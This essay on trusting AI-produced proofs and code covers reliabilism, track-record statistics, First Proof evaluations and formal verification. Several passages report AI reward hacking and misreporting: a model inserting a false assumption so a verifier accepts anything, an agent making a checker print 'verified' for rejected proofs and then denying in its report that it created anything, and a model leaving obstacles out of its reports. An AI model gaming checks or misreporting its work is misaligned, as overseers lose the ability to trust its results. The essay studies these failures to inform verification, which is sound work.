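The most serious objection to the strict view is that most of what people know would no longer count as knowledge. Hardly anyone who believes that smoking causes lung cancer has examined the studies. John Hardwig used this example in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) and argued that a layperson who has good reason to think an expert has evidence for a claim therefore has good reason to believe it too. Otherwise, nearly all of anyone's beliefs about medicine, history or machinery would be irrational. Hardwig also concluded that it is sometimes more rational not to think for oneself, because a layperson who insisted on judging the evidence would judge it worse than the expert.

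Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. None of them could have built the equipment, collected the data and done all the analysis alone, and many lacked the training to assess the others' work. If knowing a result requires having all the evidence for it, none of them knew this one. Hardwig thought we must therefore accept a surprising conclusion, either that someone can know a thing without having the evidence or that the knower is the whole group rather than any member of it.

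Mathematicians also accept some proofs on trust. Kucharski recalls in *Why the search for proof can't be separated from faith* that Jean-Pierre Serre asked in 1985 what to do with theorems whose proofs hardly anyone can check. Serre answered that one probably has to accept them on faith, which he found uncomfortable. Even Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, says in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that he tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though "not on any first hand knowledge". He knew Appel's son, who had told him about helping with the programming, and he admired Haken's modesty about the result.

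So the strict view can't work if it requires each believer to do the checking. Its defenders can reply that it only requires somebody to have done it. Hardwig himself held that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient may trust a doctor who trusts a textbook, provided the textbook's author relied on people who ran the trials. If everyone in the chain assumed that someone else had looked, the patient's trust isn't based on evidence. The same thing happens when a manager trusts the developer, the developer trusts the test file and nobody has run the tests.

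A good chain lets a reader see who checked what. One recent example is *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean version and reviewed each other's work. The author says that he read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Lean checked the paper's own proofs, but the formal version assumes most of the results borrowed from other papers without proving them. A reader has to take the author's word for what he read, but she can see whether she is relying on him, on Lean or on other papers for each part.

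### Whether a machine can end the chain

Some chains of checks no longer end with a human reader. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day after its release.

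A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of a proof, even if no person reads it, and would very probably have rejected the proof if a step had been wrong. So when people believe a theorem because the kernel accepted its proof, their belief depends on whether the proof is valid. Ensuring this was the main purpose of having a human reader, and a kernel does it much more reliably over millions of lines.

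People learn the temperature from thermometers, which don't believe or understand anything. They can learn from a kernel in the same way, which answers the objection that a kernel has no justification to pass on because it lacks belief and understanding. In both cases, people need reason to think that the instrument works. With Lean, this comes from the experts who have inspected the kernel and from those who have written rival versions of it in other programming languages. So even when the kernel does the checking, people have to supply the reasons for trusting it. As *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) points out, machines aren't the only agents involved in checking a computer-encoded proof.

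Somebody also has to compare the formal statement with the original conjecture. For the Riemann hypothesis, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem in Alpöge's code to the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Somebody still has to compare Mathlib's statement with the hypothesis, but that statement is short and public, so people can read it.

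A language model that reviews a proof is different because no fixed rule ties its approval to the validity of the argument, and it may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the proof. Its approval is more like the opinion of an adviser nobody can question closely. The value of that opinion depends on how often the model has been right before.

### Being correct and being understood

Writers who hold this view often want someone to establish that an output is correct and a human to understand why. A kernel can do much to establish correctness, but it can't give anyone that understanding. In a discussion quoted on Lean Zulip (2025), the forum of Lean's users, the mathematician Terence Tao says that machine-generated proofs can pass every test and still lack the insight that people gain by working a proof out themselves.

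Mathematicians can also learn from a proof that fails to establish its conclusion. Kempe's proof of the four color theorem was wrong, but Quanta Magazine (2023) notes that it contained key ideas of the eventual proof.

For many mathematicians, understanding is the whole purpose of the work. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of that work and theorems and proofs its residue. On this view, a correct proof that nobody understands leaves most of the job undone, even if everyone is entitled to believe the theorem. According to International Business Times, the Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the Riemann hypothesis, but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

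The company with the billing function has no such purpose. It wants to charge the right interest, and if a reliable check shows that it does, nobody there needs to gain insight from the code. Understanding still helps the company find errors that the check can't detect. Someone who knows how the contracts work may notice that the function ignores the ten days' grace, even though the code passes its tests and was judged correct.

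## The view that a track record can stand in for a check

Supporters of this view hold that a good enough track record justifies believing an AI output that nobody has checked. A person may know how often a system has been right even if she hasn't checked a particular output and couldn't follow it if she tried. Most people trust a pocket calculator on this basis, without redoing the sums.

### Reliable processes

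The theory behind this view is reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In its original form, it holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Nobody has to inspect the particular belief. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. After a good cup, the next one is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if a bad machine made the first cup by luck.

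On Goldman's account, if the coding agent's functions are nearly always right, the developer in the billing example can justifiably believe that the latest one is right, even if she doesn't know the agent's record. Critics think this standard is too weak. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think he is. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but many philosophers think he isn't justified in believing it. Someone who trusts a reliable chatbot while knowing nothing about its record is in much the same position.

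Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, avoids this problem. They wrote it for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could follow. A researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, but anyone who calls a method reliable has to give reasons. They accept four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which compare the program with the mathematical model it implements, and its results with measurements
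- robustness analysis, which looks at whether differently built models give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic

Each source must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

Not all of these sources suit a language model. Verification compares a simulation with the equations it implements, but nobody has written equations for how a coding agent should turn contracts into programs. Asking several models the same question resembles robustness analysis, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. That leaves users mainly with validation and history, which both rely on comparing earlier outputs with the right answers.

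They also have to decide which earlier outputs count. Suppose the agent's functions are right 95% of the time overall, but 99% when they only do arithmetic and 80% when they handle dates. The invoice function does both, so it's unclear which rate applies. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing the rate. A sensible company would use the narrowest group of similar functions that still contains enough checked cases to estimate a rate.

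### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company checks n outputs at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean checks, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the sample can't rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors in a million outputs. The table applies the same formula to other samples and again assumes $100,000 of harm per error.

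| Clean random checks | Highest error rate allowed | Errors in a million outputs | Expected loss per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $10 |

A record can therefore substitute for checking every output when errors do little harm, and it takes much less work, since 300 checks cover only about one in 3,300 of a million outputs. But if a single error would be a disaster, the company might want an error rate below one in a million. Supporting that would take three million clean checks, so the company would do better to check all million outputs.

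Few real records are free of errors, and a single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. A record also doesn't stop any errors by itself, though it can help the company choose between agents or decide where to focus its checking.

### Conditions on the inference

The bound of 3/n holds only if the sample is random, the checks are accurate, future tasks resemble the sampled ones, and errors do not cluster.

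If the agent's vendor chose which 300 functions to show, the record could be clean at almost any error rate. The company needs an audit, a check of a sample the producer had no influence over. Published successes in mathematics have the same weakness, since developers tend to announce the problems their models solved. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests language models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians.

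Inaccurate checks raise the upper bound on the error rate. If the checks catch only half of all errors, 300 clean results allow a rate of up to 2% instead of 1%. If they can never catch a certain kind of error, running more of them won't help. For example, the agent's own tests would miss the grace period however many functions the company ran them on.

A record on one kind of task may also be weak evidence of performance on another. An agent that did well on 300 ordinary invoices might fail on invoices in foreign currencies, and if the sample included no such invoices, the company wouldn't find out from it.

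Clustering reduces the effective size of a sample. Suppose the 300 functions came from ten sessions with the agent, and a misreading at the start of a session spoils everything written in it. The company has in effect checked only ten sessions, and its upper bound is about 26%. Repeated checks by one model have a similar weakness. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a model trained on olympiad mathematics grades each of its proofs 64 times and accepts a proof only if at least 60 grades are readable and all the readable ones are favourable. An error that the model can't recognise could pass every time. In the paper, a problem counts as solved only if an independent jury gives the proof full marks.

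### Training with verifiable rewards

Developers check many models' answers during training, even if users never check the models' answers afterwards. In training with verifiable rewards, the developer collects tasks that a machine can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, and a program gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 if the answer is right or the tests pass and 0 if not. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) note that the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, suit such training because each answer is a whole number or a formula that a machine can grade.

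Once the model is in use, there is often no marking program, and users can't check its answers against known ones because they ask questions they don't know the answers to. A reliabilist can accept this, much as patients accept a doctor who passed her exams years ago. But a model's scores during training aren't a fair record, because training fitted it to those tasks, perhaps by teaching it to pass the marking program's checks rather than to help the user. The reward also often depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number by a bad argument gets the same reward as a sound one.

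Proofs in ordinary language are a good test of whether this reliability extends to work that simple programs can't mark. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a general-purpose model scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. It also reports that a newer model solved two unpublished research problems early in its training and, by OpenAI's own estimate, at least three more as training went on. This suggests training can improve performance on work that experts have to judge. But OpenAI doesn't say what rewards it used, so the improvement may not have come from machine-marked tasks.

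### A developer's confidence in First Proof

The research problems came from First Proof, a project that Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians started in February 2026. They published ten questions from their own unfinished papers. They had proved each result in about five pages or less and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February, so no model could have learned the answers from the internet.

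The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six, numbers 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI no longer thought its attempt at number 2 was likely to be correct. That problem, in representation theory, asked whether there is always a single function that makes a certain family of integrals finite and nonzero. The other five held up better, and a month later Howlett (2026) reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that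 five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct.

Five of the six attempts that OpenAI had endorsed survived. That is impressive for research mathematics, but six is a small sample. Even if the six had been chosen at random, one failure among them would be compatible with an error rate as high as 58%.

The six weren't chosen at random, and OpenAI's confidence in them already rested on some checking. The company had asked experts for feedback before endorsing them, and it sometimes asked the model to expand a proof in response. For some problems, people picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI wrote that its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation would need to be. A user who gets one unreviewed proof from the model can't assume it has a five-in-six chance of being right.

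The experts' verdicts were uncertain too, because there was no formal grading. Howlett reports that Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of its proofs. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proofs second batch of math problems test AI*. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that models sometimes bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

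*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines one such case, Aletheia's attempt at problem 7. The attempt contained two proofs. The first had a well-hidden fatal error, and the second depended on the first. The text also left out an assumption that specialists take for granted, so an AI checker built on GPT-5.4 could easily have objected to something harmless instead of the fatal error. To see whether the checker could find the error, the researchers removed the second proof and stated the missing assumption.

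### Later rounds

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves, so nobody could help the models or select their best attempts. Thirty experts refereed 39 solutions to ten new problems without knowing which system had written each one (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections, straightforward enough not to require another review. For seven of the problems, at least one of the four systems produced a passing solution. Some verdicts were borderline, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five passes and the best system with six or seven.

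The referees often found that a solution gave great detail on the routine steps and little on the hardest ones. In some solutions, the support for a key claim was an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of papers that didn't contain the result. An unchecked proof of this kind is especially misleading, because a reader who samples a few steps will probably pick the careful ones.

The track record is short because referees can judge only a few dozen proofs in a round. An accurate automatic checker could extend the record to thousands of proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests such checkers against the second-round referees' verdicts, but leaves out one system whose proofs were full of errors. A checker that does well on the remaining proofs might do worse on proofs like the ones left out.

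The third round, in October 2026, tested whether systems could withhold wrong answers. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing for a problem got zero, which was better than the score for a wrong answer. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a system that combines Astra with other models, solved nine, at about fifty times the cost.

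Anthropic's system, Siege, withheld five of its ten answers, and three of the five it submitted were correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). If Siege had been good at withholding its weakest answers, more than 60% of the rest would probably have been right. GPT-6 Astra was right 70% of the time across all ten problems. But five answers are too few to show whether Siege's choices helped.

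Correctness also improved faster than other qualities that matter to readers. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and found even the best system's writing generally weak. Someone who knew only that Astra had solved seven problems might expect too much of its citations.

These scores don't apply to mathematics in general. The problems in all three rounds already had short human proofs. In the second round the organisers also chose problems that several models had failed to solve beforehand, so the scores may understate how well AI systems do on easier questions. AI systems do much worse on harder ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and resolved two. The other 66 attempts used up their budget without a verified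 answer, so they would have cost a user money but not given her a false proof.

Track records also go out of date when developers replace their models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A company that had audited 300 reports from the old model would have to audit a fresh sample after switching to the new one.

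## The view that machines should check every output

AI systems write faster than people can read, so some computer scientists want machines to check their work before anyone uses it. Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, argues for this in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* One of his examples is a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Anthropic's agents wrote its 100,000 lines in two weeks for under $20,000. It can build a working Linux, but nobody was formally verifying the compiler when de Moura wrote. He says it contains fixed values that serve only to pass its tests, and he thinks a program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests this way. He doesn't think human review is enough either, since reviewers missed Heartbleed, a serious bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, for two years.

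De Moura wants AI systems to prove that their programs are correct and a small kernel to check the proofs. Companies rarely proved programs correct because writing proofs by hand cost too much. Now that AI systems can write them, he expects verification to become cheap enough for ordinary software. As Lean's designer, he has an interest in this outcome, but he asks that the checker be open source and that the company selling the AI not supply it.

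Philipp has tried this approach on security software. AI agents, nearly all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust code. No person reviewed the code or the proofs. Philipp accepts the Isabelle proofs because Isabelle's kernel accepted them, and the Rust code because it passed Verus, a verification tool for Rust.

### Specification, program, proof and kernel

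Formal verification begins with a specification. Suppose a company wants a function that sorts numbers, and someone writes this:

For every list L, no number in sort(L) is smaller than the number before it.

An agent could then submit a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, along with a proof that the output is always in order. A list breaks the rule only if it contains a number smaller than the one before it, and an empty list contains no numbers. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because every step is valid, even though the program is useless.

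The specification needs a second condition. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input isn't quite enough, because the function could still drop duplicates. This version closes the gap:

For every list L and every number x, x occurs in sort(L) exactly as often as in L.

The table shows which conditions several outputs would meet if the input were 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In order | Same values | Same number of each |
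|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The agent now has to write a real sorting program. It might remove the first number from the list, sort the rest, and put the removed number back directly after all the smaller ones. The proof starts with the empty list, which is already sorted, and works up to longer lists. If the program sorts every list of n numbers correctly, it also sorts every list of n + 1, because everything before the inserted number is smaller, everything after it is at least as large, and the insertion adds exactly one copy. If the program wrongly dropped duplicates, the insertion would not always add a copy, and a sound kernel would reject any attempt to prove that it did.

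For plain numbers, the two conditions allow only one result, but they don't limit how long the function may take. If the company sorts invoices by date, the conditions also don't determine which of two invoices from the same day comes first.

The theorem about zlib has a similar gap, since it would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing. The agent's version also passed zlib's existing test suite, which such a program would presumably fail.

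De Moura suggests a shortcut for writing specifications. People and an AI system can write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI system can then write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result.

### Proof-carrying code

Someone who receives a program with a proof still has to find out whether the proof is valid. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), described how a computer can do this before it runs a program from a source it doesn't trust:

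1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which might limit the parts of memory that a program may read.
2. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient works out from the program itself what would have to be true for it to obey the policy, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.
4. If the check succeeds, the recipient runs the program as often as it likes, without monitoring it for violations.

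The third step prevents anyone from using a harmless program's proof to get a harmful one accepted. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know or trust the author.

An attached proof protects nobody until the recipient checks it. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, which introduced the method a year earlier, promises safety only "if the validation succeeds". Someone who skips this step would accept a file of random characters as readily as a valid proof. In the model of expected loss, attaching a proof leaves c, the chance that someone runs the check, at zero. But checking takes much less work with a proof attached, because the producer has already done the hard part of finding it. A computer can then check every program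 that arrives, which no human reviewer could do.

Even a completed check shows only that the code follows the policy. Necula's main example is a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only permitted memory and to return a whole number, so a routine that always returned zero would also pass.

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend the method to AI answers. For example, a tax calculation could come with a proof that it follows the published rules. An independent checker would confirm the proof before anyone acted on the answer, and the user would record a commitment to the answer and the proof in a log that nobody can alter. They exclude free-form prose, and they don't try to establish whether the inputs are genuine or the formal rules are correct. So a requirement that machines check every output can't cover most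 letters, summaries and reports.

Philipp applies the idea to the checking tools. To verify a program, Verus uses a solver called z3 to search for a case that would violate the specification. Anyone can inspect a case that z3 finds, but when z3 reports that none exists, it provides nothing to inspect. Philipp's agents therefore changed z3 so that it also outputs a certificate, a list of steps that a small verified program can check.

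Suppose z3 reports that no choice of x and y satisfies these four conditions:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

If x is false, the first condition requires y and the second forbids it, so x must be true. Then the third condition requires y and the fourth forbids it, so no choice of x and y meets all the conditions. The certificate lists the conditions used at each step, and the checker only has to confirm each step. Philipp's checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 answers that Verus relied on in 20 Rust packages, in about 22 minutes on a laptop. Seventeen packages were examples that Philipp or the agents had written and three were the checkers themselves, so the result may not carry over to ordinary software.

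### What people still have to trust

Even after a kernel has accepted a proof, people who rely on the program still have to trust several things:

- the specification, which has to describe what people want
- the kernel, which has to reject invalid proofs
- the compiler, which turns the program the proof is about into the one the computer runs
- the hardware, which has to run the checker and the program correctly
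- the assumptions about the environment, such as how the network and the file system behave

A kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement is called a soundness bug. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in algebra, explains that even one is serious because anyone who can prove a contradiction can then prove every other statement.

Lean users can also let a compiled program's result count as a step in a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that they then have to trust the entire compiler, where known bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Philipp notes that Microsoft's verification of SymCrypt, its encryption library, partly depends on such steps.

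The environment causes a different kind of problem. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a proof of a program's safety is about a mathematical model of how the program runs, which may leave out things that happen on a real machine. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook describes verified collision-avoidance software he examined while working for Amazon's drone programme. Its guarantee held only under conditions that included two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and Cook remarks that nobody would need the software if flight were that orderly.

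Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they searched for more than eight months.

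Several bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network. In one system, Verdi, the server was written to receive each request in one piece, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. In another system, Chapar, the verified algorithm needed a reliable network, but the connecting code used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated message could overwrite new data with old. Some bugs in the verification tools could make the tools report that an incorrect program was verified.

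AI-written software shows a similar pattern. In April 2026, kirancodes had a Claude agent attack the verified version of zlib with malformed inputs, and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. It also found a crash in the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory.

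Verifying a design also doesn't verify the code that people write from it. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, nevertheless describes bugs in programs based on Raft.

### Bugs in the checkers

Soundness bugs in kernels are rare, but people using AI found several in Lean in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol's help. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an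 hour later. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness bugs, which OpenAI had found through AI testing.

According to Lean, Kumar's proof exploited a bug in the kernel and a different bug in nanoda, the separately written checker that also missed the error. The earlier estimate that two independent checkers would both accept a faulty proof only 0.01% of the time assumes that the faults are honest mistakes. Someone trying to fool both checkers needs only one usable bug in each. A second checker still makes this harder, and Lean (2026) lists three independent kernels besides its own.

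An honest mistake is unlikely to be accepted because of a kernel bug. As Cook observes, the proof would have to be wrong in just the way the bug allows, so people are much more likely to prove the wrong statement. But an AI agent trained with rewards for accepted proofs might search for such a bug, or for an easier way to cheat. Philipp cites an earlier system in which the model learned to insert an instruction to assume a falsehood, after which the verifier would accept anything.

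Other tools have had similar bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Anthropic's actual formalisation took 13 million lines. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Philipp's agents found faults in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers, drat-trim, reads any number that starts with a zero as octal, so it reads 010 as 8 instead of 10. Given the conditions "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false", it wrongly accepts a one-line proof that nothing can satisfy both.

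The verified checkers in Philipp's own system did better. When the agents planted known defects, the checkers rejected every false certificate. But the ordinary code that enforced the system's rules had six gaps. For example, it stopped agents from changing a specification in an editor but not with a shell command, and it accepted all seven kinds of empty or meaningless test. Also, the tool that checked the translation from Verus to z3 ran only because the agents had been told to run it, so even a system designed to check everything depended on a check that an agent could skip. After the agents fixed these gaps, the system stopped every planted defect, though they had written the fixes with those defects in mind.

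In one attack, an agent changed the function that prints the checker's verdict so that, with a certain setting turned on, it would print "verified" for a proof the checker had rejected. The agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing. The change passed both verification and the tests because the specification didn't cover what that function printed.

### How much AI systems can verify

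Philipp's system and the zlib conversion show that AI agents can now write large verified programs, at least when the task has a clear specification. Older models struggled with much smaller tasks. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, up to ten attempts to translate each of ten Python programs into a language for verification. It needed 1.5 attempts on average for the simplest group, but never managed to verify bubble sort, a standard sorting method.

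When the model couldn't prove a complicated specification, it used the simplest one available. For a function that adds up a list, it replaced the loop with a different method and verified that. The successful verdict applied only to the new version and didn't show that the original Python worked.

Benchmark scores for this kind of work can mislead too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited 161 entries in a benchmark for verified code in Lean and found flaws in 81 of them. Language models wrote their own specifications and tried to prove them equivalent to the benchmark's. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the flawed entries and raised eight false alarms among the other 80. But in seven runs, a model proved its specification equivalent to one from a flawed entry. In three of these, the model had made the same mistake as the benchmark, so the two specifications agreed but were both wrong.

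Faulty tools can also produce false reports of success. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a proof attempt appear successful when the kernel hadn't checked any theorem.

AI-written specifications have been more clearly useful for finding bugs. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written formal models of 48 systems revealed 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89 to developers, who confirmed 68. *FM-Agent* (2026) reports 522 new bugs in four systems, 339 of them in CCC, the C compiler from de Moura's essay. FM-Agent has language models write a specification for each function and then reason step by step about whether the code meets it. When models judged the code against its specification without this reasoning, they found only 57 bugs in CCC.

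These results don't show that the specifications were good enough to rely on for a proof of correctness. A flawed specification that leads a tool to report a false bug mostly wastes a developer's time, because the developer can check the report against the program. But if the tool reports that a program meets a flawed specification, nobody is prompted to check the program for errors the specification missed.

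Little of the software that people use has been verified at all. De Moura cites Amazon's Cedar, which decides who may access what, and Microsoft's SymCrypt as examples of verification with Lean in industry. He also counts over 8,000 repositories with Lean code on GitHub, which hosts hundreds of millions of repositories. Some of the Lean repositories contain mathematics rather than software, and writing a program in Lean doesn't by itself prove anything about it.

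### Reading the specification instead of the code

The most obvious objection to this position is that people still have to check the specification, even if they no longer check the code. Philipp accepts this and calls specifications "the remaining risk". The usual reply is that a specification is much shorter than the code. In Philipp's system, people review 2,546 lines of Isabelle specifications and 2,538 lines that restate them for Verus. That is about one line for every 26 that the agents wrote in Isabelle and Rust.

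This comparison leaves out nearly 10,000 lines of other code that people have to trust but nobody read, including the code that reads input files and prints verdicts. Some of this code is less risky because other programs check its output, and Philipp tested much of the rest by comparing two versions or deliberately introducing errors.

A specification saves more reading for some tasks than for others. The conditions for sorting fit in two sentences, while a fast sorting program may run to hundreds of lines. The function in the billing example is little more than a formula for interest, and its specification would be about the same formula, so the specification would take about as long to read as the function.

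De Moura argues that proving a program correct exposes hidden assumptions, because a proof that depends on a false assumption gets stuck. This works when the program and its specification disagree. But if the agent overlooked the ten-day grace period in both, the proof would succeed, just as the tests would pass.

In the model of expected loss, 50 of the 1,000 functions are wrong, and each error costs $100,000. If the code departs from its specification in 35 of these and the specification itself is wrong in the other 15, sound machine checks on every function would stop the 35 and cut the expected loss per function from $5,000 to $1,500. If a person also read the specifications and caught 80% of the bad ones, the loss would fall to $300. But if 45 of the 50 errors were in the specifications, machine checks alone would leave a loss of $4,500, and most of the protection would come from the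 human reader.

A short specification can still be hard to get right. One of Philipp's, just under 1,000 lines long, failed four of its six reviews, which were mostly done by AI agents looking for counterexamples. The tool built on it had reported complete success every time. AI reviewers can also miss errors that a person would catch. *AI4SLT* (2026), on formalising the theory of machine learning, describes three wrong statements that passed several rounds of an AI system's own review before a person constructed counterexamples.

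Developers can look for gaps in a specification without relying only on readers by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether it still passes. A sorting program that sometimes loses a number would pass the original specification, which should alert them to the missing condition. Philipp's agents made 492 such changes to verified code, and verification rejected 396 of them. Most of those that passed were harmless or affected code whose output another program checked, but some showed that a checker could print the wrong verdict.

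These experiments cover only the kinds of breakage that someone thinks to try. Philipp's specification for one checker requires that it never accept an invalid proof, but not that it accept valid ones or keep its input secret. An agent could therefore write a checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere and still met the specification. De Moura's example is encryption code that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key. Tests would miss this, and a proof would catch it only if the specification required constant timing.

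The strongest argument for reading specifications is that they last longer than code. If an agent rewrites a compression library every week, a code reviewer has to start again each time, but someone who has approved the specification needs to reread it only if it changes. Many users can also share the work of examining a specification for a common component. The argument is weaker for a company's own billing rules, which have fewer readers and change whenever its contracts do.

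Some disagreements about a specification are about values rather than errors. De Moura gives the examples of a medical device and a voting system, and asks who decides what "correct" means. Writing the specification down lets people see what someone decided, but they still have to agree on it.

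## Does the prospect of a check make producers careful?

If a producer takes more care because someone might check its work, people can benefit even when nobody checks the output they receive. Ticket inspectors rely on this effect, since they check only a few passengers but want everyone to buy a ticket. Economists study it with the inspection game, a model in which one side decides whether to follow the rules and the other decides whether to check.

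### The inspection game

Suppose a company buys its invoice functions from a contractor. The contractor can save a sum, g, on each function by guessing the terms of the contracts instead of reading them, which makes the function faulty. Assume that careful work has no faults. A fault costs the company B unless a check catches it. Each check costs the company k and catches a fault with probability d. If the company catches a fault, the contractor pays a penalty, F.

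With g = $10, F = $200, d = 80%, k = $8 and B = $100, the two sides can expect these results from each function:

| | Company checks | Company doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor cuts corners | contractor −$150, company −$28 | contractor +$10, company −$100 |
| Contractor takes care | contractor $0, company −$8 | contractor $0, company $0 |

The −$150 is the $10 the contractor saves minus an 80% chance of a $200 penalty. The −$28 combines the price of the check with a 20% chance of missing the fault and losing $100.

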